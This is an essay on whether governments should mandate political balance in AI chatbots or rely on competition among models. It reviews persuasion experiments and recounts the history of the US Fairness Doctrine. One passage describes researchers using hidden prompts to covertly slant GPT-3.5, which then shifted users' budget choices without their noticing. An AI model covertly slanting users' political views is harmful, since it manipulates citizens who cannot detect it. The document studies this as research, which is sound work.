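# Mandated balance or market pluralism for political viewpoints in AI models

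## Two ways to govern the political viewpoints of AI models

AI models such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and xAI's Grok now answer questions about taxes, immigration, court rulings and candidates for office. Their answers can have a slant, meaning a consistent tilt towards one political side that shows up on a stated test. A government that wants to keep such a slant from moving public opinion can choose between two broad policies. The first is a balance mandate, which legally requires each developer to ensure that its own model presents contrasting political views fairly. The second is market pluralism, which lets each model have its own outlook and relies on competition among many models for variety.

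The choice between mandated balance and market pluralism predates AI. From 1949 to 1987, the Fairness Doctrine required US radio and television broadcasters to cover controversial public issues and air contrasting views on them.

### Content rules and structural rules

A balance mandate is a content rule, so whoever enforces it has to examine what the broadcaster or the model put out. A structural rule governs who may own or run media or AI systems, and how many. It doesn't regulate their content, so it can be enforced without reviewing what they produce. The Fairness Doctrine was a content rule for media, while a cap on the number of television stations one company may own is a structural rule. For AI, a law requiring every chatbot to give the main arguments on both sides whenever a user asked about abortion would be a content rule. A competition authority that stopped a leading AI developer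 from buying its closest rival would be applying a structural rule.

The policies also aim at different kinds of variety. Balance mandates aim at internal pluralism, which is variety within one outlet or model, as when a television station airs supporters and opponents of a tax bill, or a chatbot sets out both cases in the same answer. Market pluralism aims at external pluralism, which is variety across outlets or models, as when a city has a conservative and a socialist newspaper, or one company's model leans right and another's leans left. Market pluralism may need structural rules to keep the market open. The match between policy and type of pluralism is loose, since a developer can make its model even-handed even if no law requires it.

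The distinction matters most for people who consult only one source. In *No Time for Equal Time*, a 2008 law-review comment, Goodman recounts that the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which enforced the Fairness Doctrine, rejected a proposal to let one station's coverage make up for another's silence. The FCC wanted individual viewers to encounter contrasting views, and thought this far more likely if every station carried them.

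If half the public uses a left-leaning AI model and the other half a right-leaning one, the two slants may cancel out in the national average while each user hears one side. Whether that is a success depends on the policy's goal. Market pluralism could prevent any one company from pushing the whole electorate in its direction, yet still leave most citizens hearing only one side. A balance mandate is meant to fix both problems, but someone must have the authority to decide what counts as balanced.

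### Where a political tilt can enter a model

Developers first train a conversational model on an enormous body of text. The model predicts the next fragment of a passage, and the training process adjusts its internal parameters to improve its predictions. In post-training, developers shape how the model answers, for example by training it on sample replies or by rewarding replies that raters score highly. Finally, the developer, or another company that builds a product on the model, can write a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that accompanies each conversation and that users normally do not see.

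Political bias can enter at every stage of a model's development. The training text may contain more from one political camp than from another. In post-training, people have to judge which replies are fair and which questions the model should decline, and those judgements involve politics. Kuenzler and Schmid (2025), in *Communication Bias in Large Language Models*, attribute political bias to training data, algorithms and deliberate company decisions. They add that extra training meant to limit certain kinds of content can accidentally introduce bias, and that outside groups may try to influence the training data.

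Instructions alone can greatly change how a model responds to political questions. In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) made a liberal and a conservative version of GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, by placing hidden text in front of each message, without retraining the model. They then gave each version the Political Compass Test, a questionnaire that places respondents on an economic and a social axis. The neutral version declined to take a stance on 76% of the questions, the conservative version on 6% and the liberal version on none. Inspecting the training data would not have revealed these differences, because it was the same for all three versions.

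### Whether conversations with AI change political opinions

People ask chatbots political questions. *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) surveyed a representative sample of 2,499 people in the United Kingdom about the week before the 2024 general election. About 32% of chatbot users, or 13% of eligible voters, had used conversational AI to look for information relevant to their vote. Governments have begun to respond. In 2025, the United States issued an executive order against "woke AI" in federal agencies. How much this matters depends on whether the conversations change people's opinions, and several large experiments provide evidence on this.

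Before the 2024 US presidential election, Hause Lin and colleagues had more than 2,300 Americans chat with a model that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. Polskie Radio reported that the pro-Harris model moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a scale of 0 to 100, and the pro-Trump model moved likely Harris voters 2.3 points towards him. Smithsonian Magazine reported that the shifts averaged about ten points in Canada and Poland. In their commentary *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, Vargiu and Nai (2025) write that about a third of the US effect remained a month later, and that political advertising usually shifts vote choice by less than one percentage point.

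If 13% of an electorate had one such conversation and each person moved by 3.9 points, the average across all voters would move by about half a point on the scale. That is small, though smaller shifts decide close elections. This estimate assumes that every model pushes voters in the same direction. If models pushed in different directions, much of the movement would cancel out, which is the basic argument for market pluralism.

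Opinions on issues appear easier to shift than opinions of famous candidates. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 British adults, 19 models and 707 political issues. Conversations lasted nine minutes on average and moved agreement by 9.4 points on a 100-point scale in the average condition. The researchers estimated that a model with every setting tuned for persuasion would move people by 15.9 points, and those who initially disagreed by 26.5. After a month, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained.

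In that study, models persuaded people through the volume of information they gave, while tailoring arguments to the individual added less than one point. The most persuasive models packed the conversation with checkable claims, and those that did so most also tended to be less accurate. Still, 81% of the claims across all the conversations were rated as accurate. A slant can therefore work largely through the choice of true facts, without a stated opinion anywhere in the answer, which matters for any balance rule.

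Studies disagree somewhat about whether conversation itself adds to persuasion. Hackenburg's team found a conversation 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message by the same model. Argyle, Busby and colleagues found in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (2025) that neither interaction nor tailoring clearly beat a generic message. Both teams found that AI-written arguments persuade.

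Newer models have been more persuasive than campaign advertising in a direct comparison. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven models on 19,145 people. A chatbot raised the share of people in favour of letting illegal immigrants qualify for in-state college tuition by about 20 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for a campaign-style video. Claude models were the most persuasive and Grok the least. In the first of the two experiments, every model argued the side the researchers assigned to it, which was for a pro-immigration policy and against a higher minimum wage. The researchers measured opinions only straight after the conversation, so the study does not show how long the change lasts.

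*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) measured behaviour as well as opinions. In two experiments with 14,779 British adults, a conversation with an AI model raised the share who signed a real petition by 12.8 and 19.7 percentage points. The versions that changed the most minds were not the ones that gained the most signatures. Attitudes changed mainly among people who had not supported the cause, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who already did. A slanted model might therefore affect politics by mobilising people who already share its slant, and opinion surveys would miss this effect.

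All these researchers told their models to persuade, which is not what an ordinary assistant does. Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) came closer to everyday use in *DeliberationBench*. They asked 4,088 Americans to discuss policy proposals from a set of 65 with one of six models that were not told to persuade. On US political questions, participants' ratings changed by an average of 0.94 points on a scale of 0 to 10, and 44% of participants said their views had changed. The 0.94 average counts changes in either direction, including the normal variation when people answer the same question twice, so it does not measure how far the models moved people toward one side.

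The net changes tended to match those in Deliberative Polls, in which a random sample of citizens studies balanced briefing material and debates it in small groups. Hewitt and his co-authors take this as a sign that the influence is broadly benign. They also found no significant overall difference between the six models, which came from six companies in the United States and China, and this result is less favorable to market pluralism.

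The GPT-3.5 experiment suggests that hidden slant also affects users. Fisher and colleagues had 299 Democrats and Republicans discuss obscure policies and divide a city budget with one of three versions of the model, without telling them it might be biased. Democrats who worked with the conservative version cut education spending by an average of 5.7% and raised spending on veterans by 5.5%. Even the neutral version moved members of both parties leftwards on the policies that liberals usually support. Perhaps people liked unfamiliar policies better once they knew what they were. But the neutral version declined to answer most of the Political Compass questions, so a model can evidently pass such a test and still shift opinion.

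Market pluralism relies on the idea that users can know about a model's slant, but the evidence conflicts on whether knowing helps them. In Fisher's experiment, participants who noticed the bias changed their views as much as those who did not, though the researchers did not randomise who noticed. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports the opposite result from an experiment in which ChatGPT tried to talk people out of economic misconceptions.

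A chatbot's balance may also affect how often people change their opinions. In *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026), 31% of participants changed their opinion after talking with a balanced chatbot, compared with 59% after talking with one that always disagreed with them. The study had only 83 participants across three groups, so the evidence is weak at best.

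Influence is also not necessarily harmful. In trials with 2,858 people, Luettgau and colleagues found that conversations with AI raised political knowledge as much as searching the internet did. This held even when the researchers prompted the chatbots to be more persuasive, according to the UK AI Security Institute, where most of the team worked. If a rule led developers to make their models avoid politics, that benefit would be lost along with the slant.

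None of these experiments can show the effect of ordinary use, because the researchers recruited the participants and set the subject. Lin's participants knew that the model would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), the press release on that study. Hackenburg and colleagues doubted that many people would sustain long political discussions with AI outside a survey.

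Records of real conversations support the doubt. *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (Zu, 2026) classified 4.3 million of them and found political content in 3.9%, mostly requests for information, drafting or help with documents. The collections do not represent all users, but they bear little resemblance to a nine-minute argument about immigration. *What is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?* (2026) also argues that random assignment shows the effect of being given a certain kind of chatbot, but does not by itself isolate the effect of what the chatbot wrote, because a therapist and an internet troll given the same chatbot will have different conversations.

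These limits mostly suggest that the laboratory figures are too high for everyday life. But the figures could also be too low, because the experiments tested one or a few conversations, whereas a regular user may have hundreds in a year with the same model. None of the studies measured the effect of a mild slant over that time.

### How a chatbot differs from a broadcaster

Much of the case for and against balance mandates comes from broadcasting and only partly applies to chatbots. A television programme goes out to everyone at once, and a rival party or a regulator can watch it. A chatbot answers each person privately, and its answer may change with the wording of the question, so proving imbalance requires collecting or simulating many exchanges. An opponent also cannot ask for time to reply, because there is no common audience to address.

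A chatbot user also chooses the subject. According to Goodman, audiences in the broadcast era had few channels and came across whatever those channels carried, and the Fairness Doctrine relied on this to expose them to unfamiliar views. A tenant who asks a chatbot for help with a letter in favour of rent control has not asked for the landlord's case, and it is unclear what a duty to cover important public issues would mean for a system that responds to requests. But choosing the question does not give the user control of the answer. In Fisher's experiment, about 81% of participants began discussing a policy unfamiliar to them by asking what it was, and the model supplied the facts from there.

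Finally, the US Supreme Court upheld the Fairness Doctrine in 1969 on the ground that broadcast frequencies were scarce. AI developers do not hold licences to scarce frequencies. A new AI model needs chips, data and a great deal of money, but it does not take a frequency away from anyone else. The market may still become concentrated, and Kuenzler and Schmid warn of what would follow if a few corporations came to supply most of the information on which public knowledge rests. Their remedy includes both competition policy and rules on content. Such market power is a good reason for structural rules but a weaker reason to treat a developer as if it held a broadcasting licence.

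## How the Fairness Doctrine worked and was enforced

The FCC created the Fairness Doctrine in 1949, in a report on whether stations could broadcast editorials. It had banned editorials in 1941, and the 1949 report lifted the ban, according to a chronology in *Fairness Doctrine, 1971-1974*. The report also gave stations two limited duties. According to the Justice Department's *Brief for the Federal Respondents in Opposition* (1989), a station had to cover an issue only if it was vitally important and of interest to the station's community, and had to give contrasting views only a "reasonable opportunity".

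Beyond that, stations had wide discretion. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington that heard many challenges to the FCC, listed the decisions left to stations in *American Security Council Education Foundation v. Federal Communications Commission* (1979). A station decided which issue a programme had raised, whether that issue was controversial and important, which views deserved airing, who should speak for them, and for how long. It did not have to give the two sides equal time or put them in the same programme. It complied if its programming as a whole gave contrasting views a reasonable chance to be heard.

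The D.C. Circuit's *National Broadcasting Company, Inc. v. Federal Communications Commission* (1975) describes two narrower rules that accompanied the doctrine. The personal attack rule required a station to offer reply time to any identified person or group whose honesty, character or integrity was attacked during a discussion of a controversial issue. The political editorial rule required a station that endorsed or opposed a candidate to allow a reply. These were the rules directly at issue when the Supreme Court ruled for the FCC in 1969.

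People often confuse the Fairness Doctrine with the equal-time rule for candidates, a separate law that Congress wrote into section 315 of the Communications Act of 1934. If a station lets one legally qualified candidate use its airtime, it must offer equal opportunities to every other candidate for the same office. The GAO's *Selected FCC Regulatory Policies* (1979), a review by the audit office of Congress, notes that this includes a time slot with an audience of about the same size. Officials enforcing the equal-time rule can start from a list of candidates. Most of the trouble with the Fairness Doctrine began with the lack of any such official list for issues or viewpoints.

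### One complaint from start to finish

The FCC relied on complaints rather than monitoring broadcasts for fairness. A viewer had to complain to the station first and could then write to the FCC. The FCC required prima facie evidence, meaning specific facts that would show a violation if nobody rebutted them. The viewer had to name the station, the issue, and the date and time of the programme, give grounds for believing that the station had aired only one side, and say whether it had offered or planned to offer time to the other side.

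According to Rowan's *Broadcast Fairness* (1984), FCC staff filed about half of fairness complaints without replying. They answered about half of the rest with a five-page form explaining what else a complaint needed, and most people who received the form never wrote again.

One complaint that got further was about motorcycle helmets. On 22 September 1979 CBS aired a ten-minute report on motorcycle safety in its programme *30 Minutes*. The report showed badly injured riders and an engineer who called anyone who rode without a helmet a fool. One motorcyclist compared wearing a helmet to driving with blinders and earmuffs. Four days later Ed Armstrong, an officer of the motorcyclists' organisation Abate, wrote to CBS that the report was unfair to opponents of compulsory helmet laws, and asked for a rebuttal.

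CBS told Armstrong that the report was accurate and objective, and passed his letter to a programme that aired viewers' complaints. He complained to the FCC in January 1980, submitting press articles and testimony given to legislatures to show that the issue was controversial. Other motorcycling groups wrote in support. In July he turned down an offer to tape a 45-second response that CBS might not use. In September, almost a year after the broadcast, the FCC asked CBS to respond. Rowan estimated that only about one complaint in 200 reached that stage.

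CBS argued that helmets were only a sub-issue of motorcycle safety, that motorcycle safety was not a controversial issue of public importance, and that Abate had not shown any imbalance in CBS's programming as a whole. In any case, CBS said, the report had presented both sides, giving 30 seconds to an interview in favour of helmets and 15 seconds to one against. In April 1981, almost 19 months after the broadcast, the FCC accepted this last defence and closed the matter. It could not find that CBS had acted unreasonably in deciding that both sides had appeared.

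Rowan objects that the FCC timed the coverage but never asked whether it was balanced. The FCC reasoned that judging the quality of a presentation would intrude on editing. That is a respectable reason, but the FCC's count left out the scenes with injured riders, which probably strengthened the case for helmets more than either interview did.

If Armstrong had won, the FCC would most likely have put a letter of admonition in the broadcaster's file or asked how it intended to comply. The FCC used the second remedy in a San Francisco case in 1980. Between mid-March and mid-May, the radio station KKHI aired 135 advertisements for a California ballot measure on rent control, and apparently nothing against it. The opponents complained, and on 9 May the FCC gave KKHI four days to answer. On 23 May it rejected the answer and told the station that it had a duty to seek out opposing views itself.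 Five days later KKHI reported that it had given the opponents 42 free spots, which satisfied the FCC. The procedure took less than three weeks, with a vote approaching.

The FCC also had heavier sanctions, including short-term licence renewal, refusal to renew, and revocation, but it hardly ever used them in fairness cases.

### How often stations lost

In fiscal 1973 the FCC received about 2,400 complaints and required a response from the station in 94 of them, or 4%, according to figures the D.C. Circuit took from the agency's report. Rowan cites a count by the scholar Steven Simmons of 49,801 complaints from fiscal 1973 through 1976. For every thousand of those, the FCC made four inquiries to stations and ruled against a station once. The counts probably differ because the smaller one leaves out telephone calls, which made up 80 to 90% of what the FCC logged as complaints.

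In fiscal 1980 the FCC logged 10,301 fairness matters, asked broadcasters about 28 of them and ruled against the broadcaster in six. It received one or two thousand letters in an election year, so even if only letters are counted, a complainant's chance of winning was at most 0.6%. In 1981 the FCC ruled against three broadcasters, all for failing to identify a sponsor properly and none solely for imbalance.

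The doctrine still affected what stations aired. Rowan argues that stations often gave airtime to pressure groups to avoid a dispute at the FCC, and one of the 1981 cases supports him. KERO-TV in Bakersfield, California, had aired a pronuclear film three times. Its managers said they had not known that the oil company Mobil had paid for it. After a complaint, the station scheduled an hour and a half of antinuclear opinion and invited the complainant to take part. The FCC admonished KERO only for not naming the sponsor, so the official figures do not record the imbalance or its correction.

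A lawyer for the National Association of Broadcasters told Rowan that broadcasters thought their licences were at risk whenever a fairness issue came up. That fear could have led stations to avoid controversy altogether, but the complaint figures cannot show how often it did.

The fear of losing a licence had little basis in the record. The FCC took away only one licence in a case about fairness violations, that of WXUR, a conservative religious station in Media, Pennsylvania, run by Brandywine-Main Line Radio. A WXUR host had heartily agreed with a caller who blamed Jewish people for obscenity in the mail. The FCC's own hearing examiner thought it almost inconceivable that any station could have aired more varied opinions on so many issues, though he conceded that WXUR had a very poor record on personal attacks. The FCC still ended the licence in 1970, and the courts upheld the decision,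 but only partly on Fairness Doctrine grounds. WLBT in Jackson, Mississippi, also lost its licence, over racist programming, but an appeals court forced the removal after the FCC had let the station stay on air.

### Deciding what the issue is

The doctrine applied issue by issue, so much depended on how an issue was defined, as the American Security Council Education Foundation discovered. Researchers at this nonprofit, which believed that television news was too dovish, went through every *CBS Evening News* broadcast of 1972 and found 1,396 items on Vietnam and on American, Soviet and Chinese military and foreign policy. They dropped plain reports of events because attempts to find a viewpoint in them gave conflicting results. They then split the remaining 274 items, which contained explicit opinions, into sentences and sorted the sentences into three viewpoints.

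| Viewpoint | Position on US national security | Share of sentences |
|---|---|---|
| A | The threat is greater than the government thinks, or the US should do more | 3.54% |
| B | The government is right about the threat, or current efforts are adequate | 34.63% |
| C | The threat is smaller than the government thinks, or the US should do less | 61.83% |

Much of the C total came from references to the Vietnam War, but even without them C views outnumbered A views by three to one. The group asked the FCC to order CBS to give A views a reasonable opportunity to be heard. The FCC dismissed the complaint in 1977 without requiring an answer from CBS. A panel of the D.C. Circuit disagreed, but the full court then sided with the FCC by six votes to three.

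The majority held that nobody could judge balance on "national security" as a single issue, because the term covered many separate issues, including arms limitation, NATO, relations with China, and amnesty for draft evaders. The group's method counted a defence secretary's remark about missiles and bombers as conflicting with a report on the Democratic Party's amnesty policy. Neither helps a viewer to evaluate the other, so adding them up could not show whether the public had heard both sides of any issue. The majority would accept a broad issue only if an average viewer would see that a view on one part supported or contradicted a view on another. The judges also thought the burden on CBS unreasonable, since it would have had to search at least a year of news, decide which stories were relevant, and find a way to tally them.

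Chief Judge Wright agreed and also objected to the coding. Viewpoint B was the position of the government of the day, so the study treated the Nixon administration as the political centre. In 1972 Nixon was running for re-election against George McGovern, who held largely opposite views. A network that gave the two candidates equal coverage would have produced about as much B as C and almost no A, and the study would have counted that as bias. Wright thought a better study could succeed if it used a neutral baseline and a narrow issue, such as whether to raise, cut or maintain the defence budget.

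Judge Wilkey, writing for the three dissenters, said the issue was whether the country should do more, less or the same about threats to its security, and he called it "plain as day". He noted that some thirty newspaper and magazine articles had discussed the study, and that their writers had all understood it. The FCC had dealt with issues as large as abortion and women's liberation in other cases. The group had also supplied separate evidence on narrower subjects, such as Vietnam and military spending, which the FCC could have examined one at a time. Wilkey thought faults in the coding should be argued over after CBS had replied. He warned that the majority's approach would make it very difficult to bring a complaint about any major issue in American life.

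Wright's criticism of the baseline is hard to answer, but Wilkey seems right about the consequence. A network could lean slightly the same way on twenty issues, stay within reason on each, and never have to justify its overall slant. Researchers who test AI models for slant usually look for this kind of cumulative lean.

People could dispute even what a single programme was about. In September 1972 NBC broadcast *Pensions: The Broken Promise*, a documentary about workers who had lost their pensions when a plant closed, a company failed, or an employer dismissed them shortly before they qualified. Near the end, the narrator, Edwin Newman, said there were many good private plans, and he closed by calling the situation deplorable. Accuracy in Media, a group that campaigned against what it saw as biased news, complained that NBC had given a grotesquely distorted picture of the private pension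 system.

NBC replied that the programme was about some problems in some pension plans, and that because nobody denied those problems existed, there was no controversial issue to balance. The FCC decided that the programme had presented one side of a larger issue, the overall performance and proposed regulation of private pensions, and ordered NBC to air opposing views. FCC staff had first ruled against NBC on the day the network received a Peabody Award for the documentary.

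In 1974 a panel of the D.C. Circuit reversed the FCC. The panel said the FCC should have asked whether NBC's judgment was unreasonable or in bad faith, rather than substituting its own reading of the programme for NBC's, and found that the record showed neither. A dissenting judge called NBC's account of its own programme manifestly unreasonable. The decision never became a firm precedent because the court agreed to rehear the case, changed its mind, and then vacated the judgment in July 1975.

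These cases left broadcasters free to argue for a narrower or broader definition of the issue, whichever helped them. NBC said its subject was narrower than the complainant believed. CBS won against the American Security Council group because the issue was too broad, then told the FCC in the helmet case that the complainant's issue was only part of a broader one.

### Counting the views and choosing the period

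People who agreed on what the issue was could still disagree about how to measure its coverage. In 1971 the Wilderness Society complained about Esso advertisements concerning the Alaska oil pipeline. On NBC, the ratio between the two sides was 2 to 1 by total time, but almost 5 to 1 in Esso's favour by number of broadcasts. The FCC rejected the complaint, though Rowan reports that the commissioners themselves disagreed about how to calculate balance. It is hard to compare a five-minute mid-morning interview with five short evening advertisements by timing them, because the audiences differ. Timing also works badly when an issue has more than two sides.

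The result could depend just as much on the period examined. In the last month before the vote, KKHI ran almost 1.4 advertisements supporting the rent measure for every one opposing it, which looks reasonably fair. In the two months before that, it had run 135 supporting advertisements and none opposing.

The doctrine required balance over time but didn't specify a period, which made it harder for complainants to show that a station's overall programming left out the other side. The American Security Council group reviewed CBS news from 1972, 1973, 1975 and 1976, but the FCC still faulted the group for omitting almost two years of programmes and for waiting more than three years to complain. Wilkey called this "Kafkaesque", because the group had spent part of the delay waiting for CBS to reply, as the FCC's own procedure required, and part of it updating its evidence.

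Henry Geller and Donna Lampert, who later challenged the doctrine's repeal in court, proposed that the FCC review fairness over a longer fixed period, waiting until a station's licence came up for renewal, and penalise only malice. The FCC refused because it thought stations would fear a threat to their licences more than an order to air another programme, and would lose the chance to correct an imbalance quickly.

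### Deference and repeal

The FCC dealt with most of these difficulties by asking only whether a station had acted reasonably and in good faith. The pensions case had shown the problems with the alternative, in which officials would rule on what a documentary meant or how many seconds a hospital scene was worth. But the more the FCC deferred to broadcasters, the less the duty required of them, and a broadcaster with a plausible explanation was almost certain to win.

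The rule had the most force when the imbalance was easy to judge, because one side had bought a run of advertisements on a single proposal and the other had barely appeared. This was true of the KKHI case and of the case that led to the doctrine's end. In the summer of 1982, WTVH, a television station in Syracuse, New York, aired advertisements calling the Nine Mile II nuclear plant a "sound investment for New York". The Syracuse Peace Council complained that viewers had not heard the other side. The FCC agreed in 1984 and gave the station's owner, Meredith Corporation, 20 days to say how it would comply (*Syracuse Peace Council v. Federal Communications Commission*, D.C. Circuit, 1989).

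Meredith asked the FCC to reconsider, arguing that the doctrine was unconstitutional. Meanwhile, the FCC's *Fairness Report* (1985) concluded that the doctrine no longer served the public interest. The agency believed that the public now had enough outlets to hear varied views, that enforcement intruded on journalists' work, and that the doctrine discouraged coverage of controversy. But it was unsure whether Congress had made the doctrine law in 1959, and left the matter to Congress. It then declined to rule on Meredith's constitutional argument, so its finding against WTVH stood.

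The courts ended this stalemate. The D.C. Circuit held in 1986 that no statute required the doctrine. In 1987 the court told the FCC to answer Meredith's argument unless the agency chose to stop enforcing the doctrine because it was bad policy. Congress passed a bill that year to make the doctrine law, but the President vetoed it. In August the FCC voted unanimously to abolish the doctrine and cancel its order against WTVH, as the trade magazine Broadcasting (1987) reported.

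The D.C. Circuit upheld the repeal in 1989 without deciding whether the doctrine had violated the Constitution. The court found that the FCC had reasonable policy grounds, including the growth of broadcasting. By 1984, 96% of households with television could receive at least five broadcast signals, compared with 83% in 1972. The judges disagreed about ending the duty to cover controversial issues. Two accepted the FCC's prediction that stations would cover them anyway once they no longer had to air contrasting views, but Chief Judge Wald dissented on that point.

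The personal attack and political editorial rules outlived the doctrine by more than a decade. According to an FCC statement, the dispute over them began with a petition for repeal that the National Association of Broadcasters filed in August 1980. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press reports that the appeals court was still asking commissioners in December 1999 to explain why they supported the rules, and later scoffed at the FCC's claim that it needed more time.

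## Whether the Fairness Doctrine reduced controversial speech

The FCC ruled against few stations, so the doctrine probably affected speech mainly through what broadcasters did to avoid complaints. It had a chilling effect if they dropped lawful programmes for fear of legal costs or official displeasure. When the Supreme Court upheld the doctrine in 1969, it relied on the FCC's view that this danger was speculative, but said it would reconsider if experience showed that the rules reduced the volume and quality of coverage overall. In 1974 the FCC still saw no credible evidence of such a reduction, but by 1985 it had changed its mind.

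### Why airing less could be safer

In its 1985 report, the FCC argued that the doctrine discouraged controversial programmes because one of its two duties was easier to meet than the other. Stations could easily meet the duty to cover controversial issues, because the FCC presumed that they had complied and had only once upheld a complaint that a station had ignored an issue. The duty to air contrasting views arose whenever a station broadcast one side of a controversial issue of public importance, even if it could safely have ignored that issue. Each extra programme on a disputed subject therefore carried some risk of a complaint, while leaving it out carried almost no risk. A cautious manager would air only enough to satisfy the first duty.

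Replies could also cost a station money. Under a 1963 ruling, a station that sold time to one side of an issue and had not otherwise covered the other could not refuse a suitable reply just because nobody would pay for it. Selling an advertisement might therefore oblige the station to air a reply for free.

A station could lose money and staff time to a fairness complaint even if the FCC cleared it. In September 1971 a complainant accused KREM-TV in Spokane, Washington, of unbalanced coverage of a bond issue for Expo '74, an international exposition. The FCC asked the station for several rounds of answers, carried out a four-day field investigation, and cleared KREM 20 months after the complaint. By then the station had spent at least $20,000 on lawyers, besides travel and other expenses. Its president and vice-president had spent 80 hours on the case, the station manager 207 hours, and six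 members of the news staff another 194. Spokane's three television stations together reported profits of about $494,000 in 1972. If they shared those profits equally, the legal bill alone was about 12% of KREM's profit for a year.

At Rowan's rate of one inquiry for every 200 complaints, legal costs would have averaged only about $100 per complaint, even if every inquiry had cost a station $20,000. A large network could treat that as a normal business expense, but a small station had more reason to worry that it would be the one facing an inquiry. The FCC also pointed out that stations spent time negotiating over complaints that never led to an inquiry.

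A balance mandate would give AI developers a similar incentive if it allowed penalties for one-sided answers but not for refusals.

### Advertisements that stations refused to sell

Some of the best evidence of a chilling effect came from the doctrine's supporters. The Public Media Center, which helped campaign groups use the doctrine to get airtime, told the FCC about a California coalition that had campaigned for a "bottle bill", a law requiring deposits on drinks containers. In early August an industry group began advertising against the measure. Within ten days the coalition wrote to all 500 stations in the state and asked for free spots at a ratio of 2 to 1. It also urged the stations to refuse to sell time at all, which would spare them any fairness problem. Fewer than a third sold advertisements to the industry group.

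An anti-smoking group in Miami wrote to stations before the tobacco industry had bought any airtime, and ten of them then refused to sell airtime to the industry. The Glass Packaging Institute and the National Rifle Association wanted the FCC to keep the doctrine, but both complained that stations would not take their advertisements on ballot measures. The institute also said that some stations had quoted it inflated prices to cover the free replies that would follow.

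These groups had no interest in exaggerating the doctrine's harms, so they are better witnesses than the broadcasters. Their accounts show that a campaign could keep its opponents off the air with a letter, without a ruling or even a complaint. A supporter of the bottle bill might reply that the industry had far more money, and that a contest with few advertisements was fairer than one in which only one side could afford them. That argument is a reasonable defence of limits on campaign spending, but not of a rule meant to let the public hear both sides, because many listeners in this case probably heard less from either. The episode concerns only advertising, and stations may have been bolder in their news programmes.

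### The dispute over the broadcasters' testimony

For news and discussion programmes, the FCC relied largely on what broadcasters told it. The National Association of Broadcasters supplied 45 examples. A radio station in Southern California had abandoned a series on religious cults, and one in Pennsylvania had cancelled a series on the Jewish organisation B'nai B'rith because it expected complaints from extremist groups. Meredith Corporation, which owned the Syracuse station whose case later ended the doctrine, said another of its stations had turned down a paid programme on the nuclear arms race. CBS anchorman Dan Rather recalled that journalists at a Houston radio station had worried about how the FCC would react to a report, while those at the newspaper that owned the station had not.

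The doctrine's defenders, including the American Civil Liberties Union and the Media Access Project, found this record weak. They objected that the witnesses wanted the FCC to repeal the rule, that some were anonymous, and that forty-five examples were few for a whole industry. They also argued that several of the stations had misunderstood the rules and feared obligations that did not exist, and that the FCC asked so few stations to answer complaints that a reasonable manager had little to fear. One broadcaster, Westinghouse's Group W, told the FCC that it supported the doctrine.

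The FCC had a good answer to the objection that broadcasters had misunderstood the rules. A programme that a station cancels because it misread the law is still lost to the audience, and the rules were vague enough to make mistakes likely. The FCC was less convincing on the objection that broadcasters' testimony was self-interested. It said that broadcasters who admitted to timidity were testifying against their own interest, since they risked their reputations and perhaps trouble with the FCC. But the FCC was openly considering whether to keep the doctrine, so the industry had much more to gain from such testimony than to lose.

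A bigger weakness was that the testimony listed programmes the doctrine had prevented without counting those it had produced. The Public Media Center's submission also included an example of speech the doctrine had produced. An antinuclear group asked for time to answer industry advertisements before a vote, and some stations refused, saying that their news programmes already provided balance. The group filed a complaint against the largest station on a Thursday night, and by Friday night every station that had carried the industry's advertisements was running the group's for free. The FCC correctly treated this as an example of pressure on broadcasters, but listeners also heard advertisements from a side that had not paid for any. The 42 free spots on KKHI and the antinuclear programming on KERO should also be counted as speech the doctrine produced. Nobody in the 1985 proceeding measured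 the doctrine's net effect, which was what the Supreme Court had asked about.

### What happened to radio after repeal

The repeal in 1987 allowed a better test, because researchers could compare what stations chose to air before and after it. The economists Thomas Hazlett and David Sosa did this for radio in *Was the Fairness Doctrine a "Chilling Effect"?* (1997). They reported a clear break in the trend around 1987, when informational formats began to rise relative to others. Their *"Chilling" the Internet?* (1998) gives the figures in more detail.

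The study's data came from an industry yearbook that listed stations by principal format, meaning any format a station broadcast for more than 20 hours a week, so a station could have more than one. The study grouped the formats for 1975 to 1995 into music, information, religion, foreign-language or ethnic programming, and a mixed group. Information covered news, talk, combined news and talk, and public affairs.

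| | AM, 1975 | AM, 1995 | FM, 1975 | FM, 1995 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informational formats | 4.29% | 27.60% | 4.64% | 7.39% |
| Music formats | 90.8% | 51.7% | 89.8% | 79.6% |

The informational share on AM grew by about 2.4 percentage points in the twelve years before the doctrine's repeal in 1987, and by 20.89 points in the eight years after. Hazlett and Sosa found the change in the AM market statistically significant and concluded that the doctrine had kept informational programmes off the air.

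The timing and the weak effect of an earlier reform both fit the explanation that talk radio grew because the FCC ended the Fairness Doctrine. In 1981 the FCC dropped guidelines for AM stations to devote 8% of their programming, and FM stations 6%, to non-entertainment content. It also stopped requiring stations to survey community leaders about local issues and keep detailed programme logs, but it left the Fairness Doctrine in force. Hazlett and Sosa found that these changes had little effect on the supply of informational programming. If deregulation in general had produced talk radio, the rise should have started then.

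Competition from FM is a more serious rival explanation. Music sounds better on FM, which overtook AM in listening in 1979, so AM stations needed something else to broadcast. Music's share of AM formats fell by about 39 points over the whole period, but informational formats gained only about 23, and the other 16 went to religious, foreign-language and mixed formats. AM stations were evidently leaving music for several alternatives, and it is hard to see why repeal of the Fairness Doctrine would have brought more foreign-language radio. Hazlett and Sosa accept that AM had an advantage in talk, where sound quality matters less, and argue that repeal allowed stations to use it. That would explain why talk did not take off until eight years after FM overtook AM.

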